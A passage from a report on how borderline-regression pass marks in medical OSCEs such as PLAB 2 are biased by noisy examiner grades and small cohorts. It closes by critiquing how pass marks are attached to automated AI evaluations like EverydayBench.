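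With only five candidates, one score can matter a great deal. If A scores 7 instead of 11 and still gets a borderline grade, the mean score drops to 13.2, the slope rises to 6 and the pass mark falls to 7.2. Rearranging the formula shows how much each score counts:

pass mark = 0.7 × A + 0.2 × (B + C + E) − 0.3 × D

A's score counts for more than three times as much as B's because A is the only candidate at the borderline grade. D's score counts negatively. If the best candidate had scored 20 instead of 19, the pass mark would have been 0.3 lower, because the line would have been steeper and therefore lower at the borderline grade.

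### Why it displaced the borderline-group method

The older borderline-group method averages only the borderline candidates' scores. In the example, the pass mark is A's score, 11, and would fall to 7 if A scored 7. If no candidate receives a borderline grade, the method gives no pass mark.

Regression can still produce a pass mark in that case. Without A, the three candidates at grade 2 average 13.3 and D has 19 at grade 3. The line therefore falls by 5.7 marks for each grade down and reaches 7.7 at the borderline grade. Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2010) list this as an advantage in *How to measure the quality of the OSCE*. They say the borderline-group method needs at least 20 borderline candidates, while regression needs none. The calculation does work without them, but a pass mark of 7.7 here would depend heavily on D and on the assumption that the line stays straight where there are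 no data.

A small borderline group can also be unrepresentative. In most medical examinations the majority of candidates are competent, so the borderline group is in the thin lower tail of the scores. More of its members are near the top of the borderline range than near the bottom, so their average score tends to be too high.

*Comparing the cut score for the borderline group method and borderline regression* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier OSCE with 59 candidates, 12 of them borderline. The pass rate was 69% with the borderline group method and 92% with regression. The examiners had used a six-point scale with two borderline grades, and all 12 candidates had received the upper one, "borderline satisfactory". The borderline-group pass mark, which was their average score, therefore reflected candidates slightly better than borderline. Park and colleagues consider the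 regression pass mark more appropriate.

Park and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their own data, from 107 Korean medical students at eight stations. The two methods differed by 2.86 points at the station with the smallest borderline group, about 17 students, but by only 0.20 at the station with the largest. Over the whole examination, they did not differ significantly.

The bias can also go the other way. Smee, Coetzee and colleagues (2022) compared three borderline methods in a 12-station OSCE for 112 nurses in Canada. All three pass marks were between 64% and 65%, but the borderline-group method gave the lowest because low scores within the group affected it most.

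Another difficulty is that the membership of the borderline group changes between stations. Homer, Pell and Fuller (2017), in *Problematizing the concept of the ‘borderline’ group in performance assessments*, found that it varied considerably among final-year students. A student might be borderline at taking a history and good at examining a knee. Regression doesn't need a fixed group, but it still depends on examiners agreeing about what a borderline performance looks like.

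The evidence is mixed on whether regression gives a more precise pass mark than the borderline-group method. In *Quantifying error in OSCE standard setting for varying cohort sizes*, Homer, Pell and colleagues (2016) cite an error of about 2% in each station's regression pass mark for the OSCE with 59 candidates, roughly half a percentage point less than with the borderline-group method. Dwyer and colleagues found the reverse with 45 orthopaedic trainees. Both methods set the overall pass mark at 53%, but the 95% confidence interval was wider for regression (43% to 62%) than for the borderline-group method (50% to 55%). Regression's advantage is clearest when the borderline group is tiny or lopsided, and may not hold otherwise.

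### How many candidates are enough

To measure the effect of cohort size, Homer, Pell and colleagues used data from four OSCEs at two UK medical schools, each with 17 to 21 stations and roughly 250 to 300 students. They drew random samples of students from each examination, allowing the same student to appear more than once, and recalculated the pass marks. They did this 1,000 times for every cohort size from 15 upwards. The spread of the 1,000 results at each size estimates how much a pass mark depends on which students sat the examination.

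| Cohort size | Typical error, overall pass mark | Typical error, single station |
|---|---|---|
| 250–300 | about 0.3% | 1–2% |
| 50 | about 1% | not given |
| 15 | about 1.5% | 4–10% |

With more than 200 candidates, the error in the overall pass mark was below 0.5%. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, so halving it takes four times as many candidates. The pass mark for a single station is about four times less precise than the overall pass mark, as expected if errors at 20 stations are mostly independent and partly cancel out (√20 is about 4.5). An examination that also requires candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, as PLAB 2 does, relies on these less precise station pass marks.

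Homer and colleagues call the error in the pass mark unacceptably large in cohorts below 50 because it approaches the SEM of a candidate's total score, which was 2–3% in their OSCEs. For one candidate, a pass-mark error of 1% adds little, raising an SEM of 2.5% to a combined 2.7%. But it moves the boundary in the same direction for everyone, whereas errors in candidates' scores help some and harm others.

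The researchers drew the small cohorts in this study from large ones. In a large medical school, many examiners mark the same station in parallel, and their disagreements add to the error. Further analysis suggested that the study might overstate the error by about 20% for a small school with one examiner per station. However, such a school cannot compare a station's examiner with another who marks the same station.

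Four years later, three of the same researchers were more optimistic. In *Setting defensible standards in small cohort OSCEs*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) examined three kinds of real small cohorts: 198 PLAB 2 examinations with 30 to 35 candidates each, a second round of testing for 20 to 50 weaker medical students, and a course for physician associates with 20 to 30 students. They judged each station mainly by R², the share of the variation in item scores that the straight line accounts for. R² runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.8 in the five-candidate example. They also looked at the plots to see whether the examiners had used enough of the scale.

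By these criteria, regression worked at 95% of PLAB 2 stations, 86% of second-round examination stations and 88% of physician associate stations. The average R² in PLAB 2 was 0.75. PLAB 2 candidates vary a great deal, with a median station pass rate of 74%, and this probably helped by giving examiners both weak and strong performances to grade. The researchers warn that regression may be unsuitable for small groups of very similar candidates, such as those in highly specialised postgraduate examinations.

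A satisfactory R² does not show that a pass mark is stable, though. In the five-candidate example, cutting A's score from 11 to 7 lowers the pass mark by 2.8 but raises R² from 0.80 to 0.94. PLAB 2 stations that the GMC used repeatedly give better evidence of stability. The standard deviation of a station's pass mark between examinations was typically 5.6% of the available marks, or about 0.7 of a mark out of 12. Homer and colleagues describe this as broadly stable. But scaling the station errors from the earlier 2016 study to 32 candidates with the square-root rule gives about 3–6%, which is close to the later result. The papers differ mainly in how much error is considered tolerable.

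In *Can borderline-regression method be used to standard set OSCEs in small cohorts?*, Moreno-López and Hope (2022) also defend the method. They analysed three years of OSCEs at the dental school in Aberdeen, with around 20 students per sitting and 25 marks per station. At stations where examiners used at least four of the five grades and R² was typically above 0.5, the pass mark varied by only about one mark from year to year. Where examiners used fewer grades and R² was low, the pass mark varied so much that the same performance could pass one year and fail the next.

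They also generated artificial cohorts of 20, 150 and 1,000 by resampling their own students, and found that small samples were much less of a problem at good stations. This is weaker evidence than the year-to-year comparison, because a thousand students drawn from the same 20 will reproduce the line for those 20 very precisely, including whatever was unusual about them.

Despite these defences, Lunn, Harrison and McLachlan (2026), in *Two-point regression standard setting, improving discrimination at both ends*, still quote the old rule of thumb of at least 50 to 70 students. A single number is probably too crude, since 30 candidates whose grades span the whole scale can determine the regression line more precisely than 60 who nearly all receive the same grade. The rule is still a warning for AI evaluation, where there may be only a handful of systems to grade.

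### Where to read the line

The formula needs a number for the borderline grade, which is not always obvious. Edinburgh's mark sheet, for instance, has two borderline grades. An examining body with such a scale could read the pass mark off the regression line at the upper one, the lower one, or halfway between them. With a slope of 4, as in the five-candidate example, moving that point by half a grade changes the pass mark by two marks.

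The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists uses six grades, including "borderline pass" and "borderline fail". Pearce, Mogol and colleagues (2024) report in *Which way were you leaning?* that examiners found the two easy to tell apart and that the grades also differed in the data. The college told examiners to treat "borderline pass" as describing the minimally competent candidate, which defined the standard before anyone saw the results.

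Dizon, Malcolm and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, used 3.5, the midpoint of a six-point scale, as the borderline grade in a practice examination on rare hormonal conditions. Five endocrinology residents and five general internal medicine residents took it. The overall result looked sensible, because all the endocrinology residents passed and all the others failed. But at the station on Graves' disease in pregnancy, the pass mark was 7.4 out of 10 and the best score was 7.3, so nobody passed. The pass mark alone isn't enough to tell whether the examiner thought all ten were inadequate or whether ten candidates were too few to estimate the regression line reliably.

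Lunn and colleagues' paper shows the size of the effect most clearly, although their aim was to set a second threshold, for excellence. They read the same regression lines at several points. Their data came from ten OSCEs with 1,531 student results, graded from 0 (fail) to 3 (exemplary).

| Grade at which the line is read | Average score required | Students who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (borderline) | 51% | 98% |
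| 2 (competent) | 71.8% | 39% |
| 2.25 | 77.2% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 82.3% | 5% |
| 3 (exemplary) | 92.7% | 1 student |

One grade corresponds to about 21 percentage points, so an examining body that read these lines at grade 1.5 instead of 1 would raise its pass mark by about ten points. That is far more than the error from even a very small cohort. Lunn and colleagues recommend choosing the excellence threshold before the examination, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can pick the proportion of students who reach it. The same applies to a pass mark.

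Moreno-López and Hope define grade 2 of their five grades as borderline, but their formula multiplies the slope by the "median of ratings". On a scale from 1 to 5 the median is 3, which they define as satisfactory. If they applied the formula as written, their pass marks are one grade too high, because they are set for a satisfactory student rather than a borderline one.

Numbering the grades also assumes that they are equally far apart. McGown, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories*, tested this with 117 examiners from two UK medical schools. The examiners placed typical candidates on a slider from 0 (fail) to 1 (excellent). Equal spacing would put borderline pass, clear pass and good at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, but the average positions were 0.33, 0.55 and 0.77. The examiners therefore saw the step from fail to borderline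 pass as about one and a half times as large as each of the others.

When McGown and colleagues recalculated 94 station pass marks with the examiners' spacing, every one rose, on average by about 1% of the available marks. Most of the change comes from candidates with a fail grade, because the grades from borderline upwards are still almost evenly spaced. The five invented candidates, none of whom failed, would have exactly the same pass mark as before. The assumption of equal spacing is false, but it did fairly little harm in the real examinations. With the new pass marks, 92 more of the 11,346 station results became fails, but only one more of the 1,191 students failed overall.

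### Curved relations and low R²

Fitting a straight line also assumes that each step up in grade brings the same number of extra marks. Pell and colleagues describe a station on needlestick injuries where this was not true. Some of the 241 students earned many marks for following the right process but made poor decisions about safety, and their examiners failed them. A straight line gave an R² of 0.40, and a curve with two bends fitted significantly better (R² = 0.47). The school rewrote the station and its checklist, which had given too little weight to safe management.

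Mr Jones's examiner could produce the same pattern by failing the charming student who scored 34 out of 40. A high score at the fail grade raises the lower end of the line. Suppose, in another invented example, that equal numbers of candidates receive grades 0, 1, 2 and 3, with average scores of 10, 10, 14 and 18. The line gives a pass mark of 11.6 at grade 1, even though the borderline candidates averaged 10. Many of them would fail because weaker candidates scored too highly on the checklist.

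Pell and colleagues treat an R² above 0.5 as a sign of a reasonable relationship between grades and scores. When R² is much lower, the slope may be uncertain or close to zero. A slope close to zero makes the last term of the formula almost disappear, so the pass mark moves towards the mean score, which is far too high for a competent cohort. Random error in the grades also flattens the line and so moves the pass mark towards the mean.

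The lowest R² in the PLAB 2 data, 0.10, came from one use of a station about a urinary problem. The examiner gave most candidates high grades and high scores, with little spread in either. The GMC used this station 22 times, usually with a good R² (the median was 0.70). The use with the lowest R² had the highest pass mark, so an examiner who was probably lenient made the station harder to pass. R² and the pass mark were much less closely related across all 3,564 station results, with a correlation of −0.13.

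Homer, Fuller and Hallam suggest keeping a pass mark from an earlier, larger cohort in reserve for such cases. They used one for a knee examination taken by 22 students, where the examiner had awarded only two of the five grades and R² was 0.14. Examiners without an earlier pass mark can use an Angoff panel instead, since its estimates do not depend on cohort size. But panellists tend to avoid extremes. In one of the physician associate examinations, the Angoff pass marks for individual stations spanned 19 percentage points, while the regression pass marks spanned 39. The Angoff pass marks were higher than the regression ones at the hard stations and lower at the easy ones, and the overall Angoff pass mark was 69%, against 66% for regression.

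A very high R² can be suspicious too. Pell and colleagues warn that if the global grades are described in too much detail, examiners may simply translate one result into the other. The points then lie close to the line because the grade repeats the item score instead of recording a separate judgement of the performance.

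## How grading error moves the regression pass mark

Two experienced examiners can watch the same performance and disagree about whether it was borderline or satisfactory. Borderline regression puts these grades on the horizontal axis, so random error in them flattens the regression line, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Adding candidates reduces sampling error and averages out random errors in the item scores, but it doesn't reduce attenuation. A station with 10,000 candidates could therefore have a precisely estimated pass mark that is still too high or too low.

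### The size and direction of the bias

Suppose every performance has a true grade, meaning the average grade it would get from a great many qualified examiners. The grade that one examiner records is the true grade plus a random error. The reliability of the recorded grades, written λ (lambda), is then:

λ = variance of true grades ÷ variance of recorded grades

The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of grades and scores (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the grades. If the errors in the grades have nothing to do with the scores, they leave the covariance alone but increase the variance, so the slope shrinks:

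fitted slope = λ × true slope

Health researchers face the same problem when they relate an imprecisely measured risk factor to an outcome. Two papers on correcting for it, *Regression dilution bias* and *Reflection on modern methods*, give the same formula. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to any errors in the other variable. The second assumption is doubtful in an OSCE, where one examiner usually gives both marks, but the simple case is worth finishing first.

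When the line flattens, it pivots around the point at the mean grade and mean score. The two pass marks are:

true pass mark = mean score − true slope × (mean grade − borderline grade)

fitted pass mark = mean score − λ × true slope × (mean grade − borderline grade)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the bias:

bias = (1 − λ) × true slope × (mean grade − borderline grade)

Grading error makes the pass mark too high when most candidates are better than borderline, and too low when most are worse. If the average candidate is borderline, the pass mark is right however noisy the grades are. In the rest of this report, "the borderline-regression problem" means this error in the pass mark.

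The invented station from the previous section had a mean score of 14, a mean grade of 2 and a slope of 4, which put the pass mark at 10. If those are the true values for a large cohort and λ is 0.75, the fitted slope is 3 and the pass mark rises to 11. If a weak cohort with a mean grade of 0.5 and a mean score of 8 takes the same station, the true pass mark is still 10, but the fitted one is 8 + 3 × 0.5 = 9.5. Candidates in the strong cohort therefore need 1.5 more marks to pass than those in the weak one, even though the station and the standard are the same. With noisy grades, a cohort's mean grade only partly offsets its mean score, so the standard is no longer fully absolute.

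Like any reliability, λ falls when the candidates are very alike. Grading error therefore moves the pass mark most when the candidates are uniformly good, because λ is low and their mean grade is far above borderline.

### Averaging the borderline candidates instead

Grading error can also move the pass mark in the older borderline-group method, even though that method fits no line, because some candidates who receive a borderline grade are not borderline. Suppose 200 candidates take a station. The examiner grades a fifth of the performances one grade too low and another fifth one grade too high, except that no grade can go below 0 or above 3.

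| True grade | Candidates | Average score | Receive a borderline grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fail) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 (borderline) | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| 2 (satisfactory) | 100 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 (good) | 50 | 18 | 0 |

The correct pass mark is 10. The borderline-group method gives 11.6, the average score of the 46 candidates graded borderline. This is too high because there were far more satisfactory candidates to mark down to borderline by mistake than failing ones to mark up. A regression line through all 200 candidates' results gives 11.3. The errors are similar because a regression line estimates the average score of the candidates who receive each grade, and the borderline-group method calculates that average directly for the borderline grade.

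The formula gives a bias of 0.9 marks in this example, but the regression pass mark is 1.3 marks too high. The formula is only approximate for real grades because grading errors depend on the true grade. On a four-grade scale, work that deserves the top grade can only be graded too low, and work that deserves the bottom grade can only be graded too high.

A common check on a station's quality would probably miss this. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, look at how many candidates graded borderline pass the station. They expect a fairly even split, with somewhat more passes than fails, and treat an uneven one as a warning. In a station that 230 fourth-year students took, 26 of the 48 students graded borderline passed. In the invented station, if everyone scored exactly the average for their true grade, 20 of the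 46 candidates graded borderline would reach the regression pass mark of 11.3. That split looks close to even, but the 20 who pass are all satisfactory candidates wrongly graded borderline, and every truly borderline candidate fails.

### When one examiner gives both marks

So far we have assumed that errors in the grades are unrelated to the scores. In most OSCEs, though, the examiner who gives the grade has just marked the items. An examiner who likes a confident candidate, or who misses a dangerous omission, may be too generous with both the item marks and the grade.

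Shared errors of this kind make the line steeper. Suppose that an error of one grade comes, on average, with an error of k marks in the item score. The slope then becomes a weighted average of the true slope and k:

fitted slope = λ × true slope + (1 − λ) × k

bias = (1 − λ) × (true slope − k) × (mean grade − borderline grade)

For the earlier strong cohort (true slope 4, λ = 0.75, mean grade 2, mean score 14), the pass mark depends on k as follows.

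| Marks that go with an error of one grade (k) | Fitted slope | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

If k equals the true slope, the bias disappears, even though a quarter of the variance in the grades is still error. A candidate whom the examiner overrates by one grade then also gets four extra marks, and so scores the same as a candidate who is really one grade better. If k is larger than the true slope, the bias reverses and the pass mark for a strong cohort is too low. Nobody could distinguish these cases by looking at the plot, because shared errors also bring the points closer to the line and so raise R², the usual sign of a good station.

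Constant severity, where a station's only examiner is equally harsh with every candidate, moves all the points together and leaves the slope unchanged, and it makes more candidates fail only when the grades are harsh. If the examiner takes two marks off everyone's item score but grades normally, the pass mark also falls by two and the same candidates pass. If the examiner marks the items normally but sets everyone's grade half a grade too low, the pass mark rises by two (half the slope) and more candidates fail. If the examiner does both, the pass mark stays at 10 while every score is two marks lower, so more candidates fail again.

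*Re-conceptualising and accounting for examiner (cut-score) stringency* (Homer, 2020) measures how much pass marks depend on the examiner. The data covered 349 sittings of PLAB 2, with 547 examiners and 330 stations. Each station had one examiner all day, who marked up to 36 candidates. Homer modelled 6,214 station pass marks as the sum of an examiner effect, a station effect, an examination effect and a remainder. Examiners accounted for 56% of the variance and stations for 6%. The average pass mark derived from an examiner's marks ranged from 3.84 to 8.11 out of 12, though part of this range reflects which stations each examiner happened to get.

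This result is a concern for a method whose pass marks are meant to follow the difficulty of the task, but most of the variation averages out over 18 stations. Homer calculated a "fair" pass mark for each examination, as if examiners of average severity had marked every station, and the actual pass mark was always within about five percentage points of it. The fair pass mark averaged 47.25%, slightly higher than the actual average of 46.31%.

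That comparison removes differences between examiners but cannot detect attenuation. Homer had only the station pass marks, not the candidates' results, and each pass mark already came from a fitted line. If noisy grades had made every line too flat, the fair pass marks would also have been biased.

### The evidence from 442 examinations

Two years later, Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed candidates' own marks from 442 PLAB 2 examinations between November 2016 and March 2020. The data covered 313,593 encounters between a candidate and a station, involving 862 examiners and 17,604 candidates (a second attempt counted as a new candidate). Examiners and stations recurred in different combinations, so a statistical model could estimate how much of each mark was due to the candidate, the station, the examiner and the examination. Homer fitted one model to the item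 scores and another to the grades.

| Source of variance | Item scores | Global grades |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Station | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Examiner | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Examination | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unexplained | 66.5% | 75.9% |

Differences in examiner severity accounted for about twice as large a share of the variance in scores as in grades. Examiners who were more severe in their scores also tended to be more severe in their grades (correlation 0.76). However, the grades had more unexplained variance and were less reliable than the scores over a whole examination (0.69 against 0.75).

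Homer then repeated the borderline regression using the models' estimates instead of the examiners' recorded marks. The two regression lines, averaged over 7,877 uses of a station, were as follows.

| Grade | Score on the line, recorded marks | Score on the line, modelled marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fail) | 3.55 | 2.51 | +1.04 |
| 1 (borderline) | 5.61 | 5.24 | +0.37 |
| 2 (satisfactory) | 7.68 | 7.97 | −0.29 |
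| 3 (good) | 9.74 | 10.70 | −0.96 |

The line through the recorded marks is flatter than the line through the modelled marks, rising by about 2.06 marks per grade instead of 2.73, and it is higher at the borderline grade. The average pass mark for a whole examination was 46.76% with the recorded marks and 43.66% with the modelled ones. The recorded marks gave the higher pass mark in almost every examination. Homer had not anticipated this and knew of no earlier evidence for it.

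With the lower pass marks and the modelled scores, 97.1% of candidates would have passed, compared with 87.2% on the recorded marks. The change turned 1,750 fails into passes and no passes into fails. Both pass rates are hypothetical. The real PLAB 2 pass marks were higher because the GMC added an SEM, required candidates to pass a minimum number of stations and, during the period, began to read the line at 1.2 instead of 1. The lower pass mark probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the modelled scores are also less spread out than the recorded ones, so fewer of them would fall below a pass mark well under the mean.

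### Checking the formula

The ratio of the two slopes, 2.06 ÷ 2.73, implies a λ of about 0.76. With the mean grade of 1.66 and a borderline grade of 1, the formula gives:

bias = (1 − 0.76) × 2.73 × (1.66 − 1) ≈ 0.43 marks out of 12, or 3.6%

The observed difference was 0.37 marks, or 3.1%, so the calculation gives the right direction and close to the right size. An exact match was unlikely because the slopes and the mean grade are averages over thousands of stations, and the product of averages is generally not the average of the products. This λ comes from the slopes rather than from a separate measurement of how well examiners agree, so the calculation confirms only that the lines pivot near the mean, as expected.

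A stricter check uses the variances in Homer's model for grades. Within one station, the candidates' general ability contributes a variance of 0.091 and the unexplained part contributes 0.726. If the unexplained part were all independent error, λ would be 0.091 ÷ 0.817, or 0.11, and the fitted slope would be only 0.3 marks per grade. Every pass mark would then be close to the mean score. The actual slope was 2.06, so most of the unexplained part must affect scores and grades together. For the formula for shared errors to give this slope, k would have to be about 2.

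Some of that shared part is surely not error. The model gives each candidate a single level of ability for the whole examination. A generally good doctor who has never learned to examine a knee will do badly at the knee station, and a low score and a low grade there are both correct, but the model treats this performance as a deviation to remove. Homer acknowledges that the model cannot account for candidates whose performance really differs from station to station. To the extent that it does differ, the recorded line is not too flat, and the modelled line describes general ability rather than performance at the station. The bias in PLAB 2 may therefore be much smaller than three percentage points. With one examiner per performance, nobody can tell a candidate's real lapse from an examiner's mistake that affected both the score and the grade.

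Homer attributes the bias mainly to differences in examiners' severity. This seems doubtful for stations with one examiner, because constant severity cannot change the slope. Differences in severity can change the slope when two examiners mark different candidates at the same station and the examining body fits one line to all the candidates. The difference in how severely the two examiners grade is then part of the error in the grades, and it flattens the line unless the scores they give differ correspondingly.

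Such differences are common. *Going beyond hawks and doves* (Homer, 2025) draws on data that include 10,226 uses of a PLAB 2 station with two examiners in parallel. Homer drew a separate regression line for each examiner, and the median area between the two lines was 5.7% of the whole plot. In 56% of cases the lines crossed, which means one examiner gave higher scores to weak candidates and the other gave higher scores to strong ones. It made little sense to call either examiner harsher in those cases. In one extreme case, candidates with the same grade scored about two marks out of 12 more with one examiner than with the other. Nine candidates whom the stricter examiner had graded satisfactory would have failed the station, while everyone with that grade from the other examiner would have passed. The GMC removed the station from that examination.

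### A result in the opposite direction

Homer cautions that the 2022 finding comes from a single examination and that the analysis treats the modelled marks as perfectly reliable, which no real marks are. Homer thinks that other OSCEs must have similar problems and that the direction of the effect is likely to be the same wherever the pass mark is low in the range of candidates' ability, but could be reversed elsewhere.

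*Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs* (Homer, 2023) soon reversed this result, using the same 313,593 encounters but a different model, which predicted each item score from the examiner's grade. The model allowed examiners to differ in how many marks they gave overall and in how many extra marks went with each extra grade. The first difference accounted for 34% of the variance left after accounting for the grades, and the second for 7%. Homer then estimated what each candidate would have scored with a typical examiner, given the same grade. This time the actual pass mark for an examination was, on average, 1.1 percentage points *lower* than the fair one.

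The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 model assumes that the grades contain no error, so it leaves no room for attenuation. Its typical slope is 17.5 percentage points per grade, or 2.10 marks out of 12, almost exactly the slope of the line through the recorded marks in 2022. The analysis thus accepts the flatter line as correct and examines the effect of making examiners' item scores comparable. The candidates' fair scores were also 1.0 points higher than their actual scores, which nearly offsets the change in the pass mark.

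Neither assumption is quite believable, because examiners do make mistakes in their grades and some of what the 2022 model removed as error was real performance. Homer sees the joint use of scores and grades as a relative strength of the 2023 study, and concludes that modelling assumptions can lead to contradictory findings even with the same data. But the 2022 analysis is more relevant to whether noisy grades move the pass mark, because the 2023 analysis rules out that effect by assumption.

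Both papers call for simulations, in which researchers would set the true grades themselves and so know them. Nobody appears to have published one for the regression pass mark, or an independent replication or rebuttal of the 2022 result. The closest work is *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* (Yeates and McCray, 2024), which simulates a method for comparing groups of examiners through videos that they all mark. It tests how accurately the method adjusts candidates' scores but does not examine the pass mark. Examining bodies have not changed their practice. Lunn and colleagues fitted ordinary least-squares lines in August 2026, and *Evidencing improvement in examiner calibration in OSCEs* (Homer and Ababei, 2026) reports that PLAB 2 still uses borderline regression.

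The algebra is sound, but the size of the bias in real examinations is uncertain, and even its direction depends on how much of the error the two marks share. The best estimate comes from one researcher's work on one examination, and he is an occasional paid consultant to that examination's panel.

### Whether a high pass mark protects patients

The GMC had no plans to change PLAB 2 as a result of the 2022 finding. Homer explains that the error typically raises the required standard and so gives patients greater protection. This is a reasonable first response, because a licensing body that passes an unsafe doctor exposes patients to harm, whereas a safe doctor who fails can usually try again. The GMC already accepts this trade-off when it adds an SEM to the pass mark. In Homer's 2020 data, the addition averaged 3.6 percentage points and brought the final pass mark to at least the fair one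 in 96% of examinations.

But attenuation is a poor way to provide the protection, because the amount depends on how badly the examiners grade. For a strong cohort, more careless grading produces a higher pass mark. Since 2016 the GMC has improved its examiner training and written clearer descriptions of adequate performance, and the gap between paired examiners' lines has narrowed. If the grades have also become more reliable, the pass mark for strong cohorts will have fallen slightly, although nobody decided to lower the standard.

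The protection also disappears when patients need it most, in a cohort whose average candidate is below borderline, because independent grading error then makes the pass mark too low. This might happen in a resit for candidates who have already failed once. When the bias makes the pass mark too high, safe candidates who fail because of it may lose months of work and have to pay for another attempt.

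An examining body that wants a stricter standard can set one directly. When the GMC began reading the pass mark off the regression line at 1.2 instead of 1, it raised the pass mark by about 0.4 marks out of 12, or 3.4 percentage points, on the average line in the 2022 data. That increase is slightly larger than the whole estimated bias, and the GMC can explain and defend the decision.

Correcting the bias would be harder. If the errors are independent, dividing the fitted slope by λ restores the true one. In the example with a true slope of 4, this turns the fitted slope of 3 back into 4 and the pass mark of 11 back into 10. But if shared errors had already brought the slope up to 4, the same correction would raise it to 5.3 and drop the pass mark to 8.7, further from the true value than the uncorrected mark. The examining body would therefore first have to make the errors independent, for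 instance by having one examiner mark the items and another give the grade, and then collect a second, independent grade for enough of the performances to estimate λ. Few OSCEs can spare the examiners for that, though second grades would be much easier to get for the stored output of an AI system.

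## Pass marks already used on automated evaluations

Several groups already attach a pass mark to an automated evaluation, though none of those described here used an Angoff panel or a regression line. They take the mark from a human examination, choose it themselves, base it on the scores of a human group, or calculate it from an error rate they can accept. A medical examining body has to explain what level of competence its pass mark represents and why that level corresponds to that score on the test, and it is fair to expect the same of these groups.

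### Pass marks borrowed from human examinations

Borrowing an exam's pass mark takes no extra work and gives a result anyone can understand, that the model passed the exam. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten language models sample examinations from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which certifies specialists in privacy and AI governance. On the 90 questions about US privacy law, GPT-5 got 93.4% right and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 81.1%.

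It is unclear whether Llama passed. The IAPP reports scores on a weighted 500-point scale, where 300 is a pass, and keeps the weights secret. Witherspoon and colleagues write in one place that 85% correct is generally understood to guarantee a pass, and in another that the pass mark roughly translates to 66–83% correct. That range is about 60 to 75 correct answers on a 90-question examination, and Llama had 73.

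The IAPP could resolve this by publishing the conversion, but the sample examinations would still not be the official ones. If their questions are easier, a model can reach the official pass mark without meeting the official standard.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, moved even further from the original examinations. They pooled 689 questions from the study guides for four construction certificates and compared the models' scores with a typical human pass mark of 70%. GPT-4o averaged 82% and Claude 3.7 averaged 83%. One of the four examinations covers fundamentals and another, which supplied 489 of the questions, covers advanced applications, so the two have different borderline candidates. No human candidate sits the pooled test, and the 70% mark was not based on a judgement of what anyone should score on it.

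Both models correctly answered only about 40% of the questions that refer to a figure. There are nine of these, so a model that could not read a construction drawing at all would lose at most 1.3 percentage points and could still pass easily.

A model that reaches a pass mark taken from a human examination has done about as well on those questions as a person who barely passes. This comparison is useful, but it does not certify the model, because the examining body chose the mark for human candidates, and a model with the same total as a person may have different gaps, as appeared to happen in the Spanish specialty examinations.

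### Pass marks chosen by the benchmark's designers

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, wrote both the test and the pass mark. Their 77 tasks are everyday requests that require the live web, such as planning a trip or comparing products. At least three curators worked on each task. They divided the expected result into components, 4.3 on average, and described in advance what work scoring 1, 3 and 5 would look like on each. A model grader, GPT-5.4, then scores every component of the finished work. The overall score is the weighted average of the component scores, expressed as a percentage of the maximum:

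pass if overall score ≥ 85% and every component score ≥ 3

In a hypothetical task with four equally weighted components, scores of 5, 4, 4 and 4 total 17 out of 20 (85%), and the work passes. Scores of 5, 5, 5 and 2 give the same total, but the work fails because one component is below 3.

This minimum for each component makes the rule partly conjunctive, but it has little effect. In the invented task, it fails only one combination that would otherwise pass, three 5s and a 2, because a single 1 already pulls the total below 85%. In the real data, removing the minimum would have passed only 5 more of the 1,463 runs. Raising it to 4 would have failed 43 more.

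The overall pass mark matters far more. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results for 19 configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it.

| Pass mark | Runs that pass, all configurations | Runs that pass, Claude Opus 5.5 | Rank correlation with the results at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.86% | 85.71% | 0.974 |
| 80% | 44.09% | 75.32% | 0.979 |
| 85% | 31.72% | 54.55% | 1 |
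| 90% | 18.39% | 33.77% | 0.942 |
| 95% | 7.38% | 11.69% | 0.868 |

The ranking of the configurations barely changes between pass marks of 75% and 90%, so the pass mark matters little to someone choosing between systems. It matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on a system at all, because Claude Opus 5.5 completes six tasks in seven satisfactorily at a pass mark of 75% and about one in nine at 95%. The stable ranking is not evidence for any of these marks, since it would be much the same whichever one the designers had picked.

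Huang and colleagues justify the 85% pass mark by pointing out that work must average 4.25 out of 5 to reach it, which they describe as better than "good", with a substantial share of the components matching the top description. This does not explain why work averaging 4.25 is satisfactory and work averaging 4.1 is not. They also compared the grader with two people on 72 components. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with them was 0.63, close to the 0.64 between the two people. But these people scored components and did not judge whether a whole piece of work was good enough to use, so the comparison does not support 85% in particular.

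The 85% pass mark has the same problem as other fixed percentages, because it applies to all 77 tasks even though some have more demanding descriptions than others. While writing the descriptions, the curators could also have estimated the component scores that barely satisfactory work would get on each task. This would have given each task its own pass mark, by a procedure much like Angoff's.

Scores also fall as the work ages, because the grader checks claims against the cited web pages as they stand on the day of marking, and an outdated price counts against the work. When Huang and colleagues had the same work marked again, the mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Checking against current pages makes sense for a user who is about to buy something, but it means that unchanged work can pass one month and fail the next.

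### Pass marks taken from a human reference group

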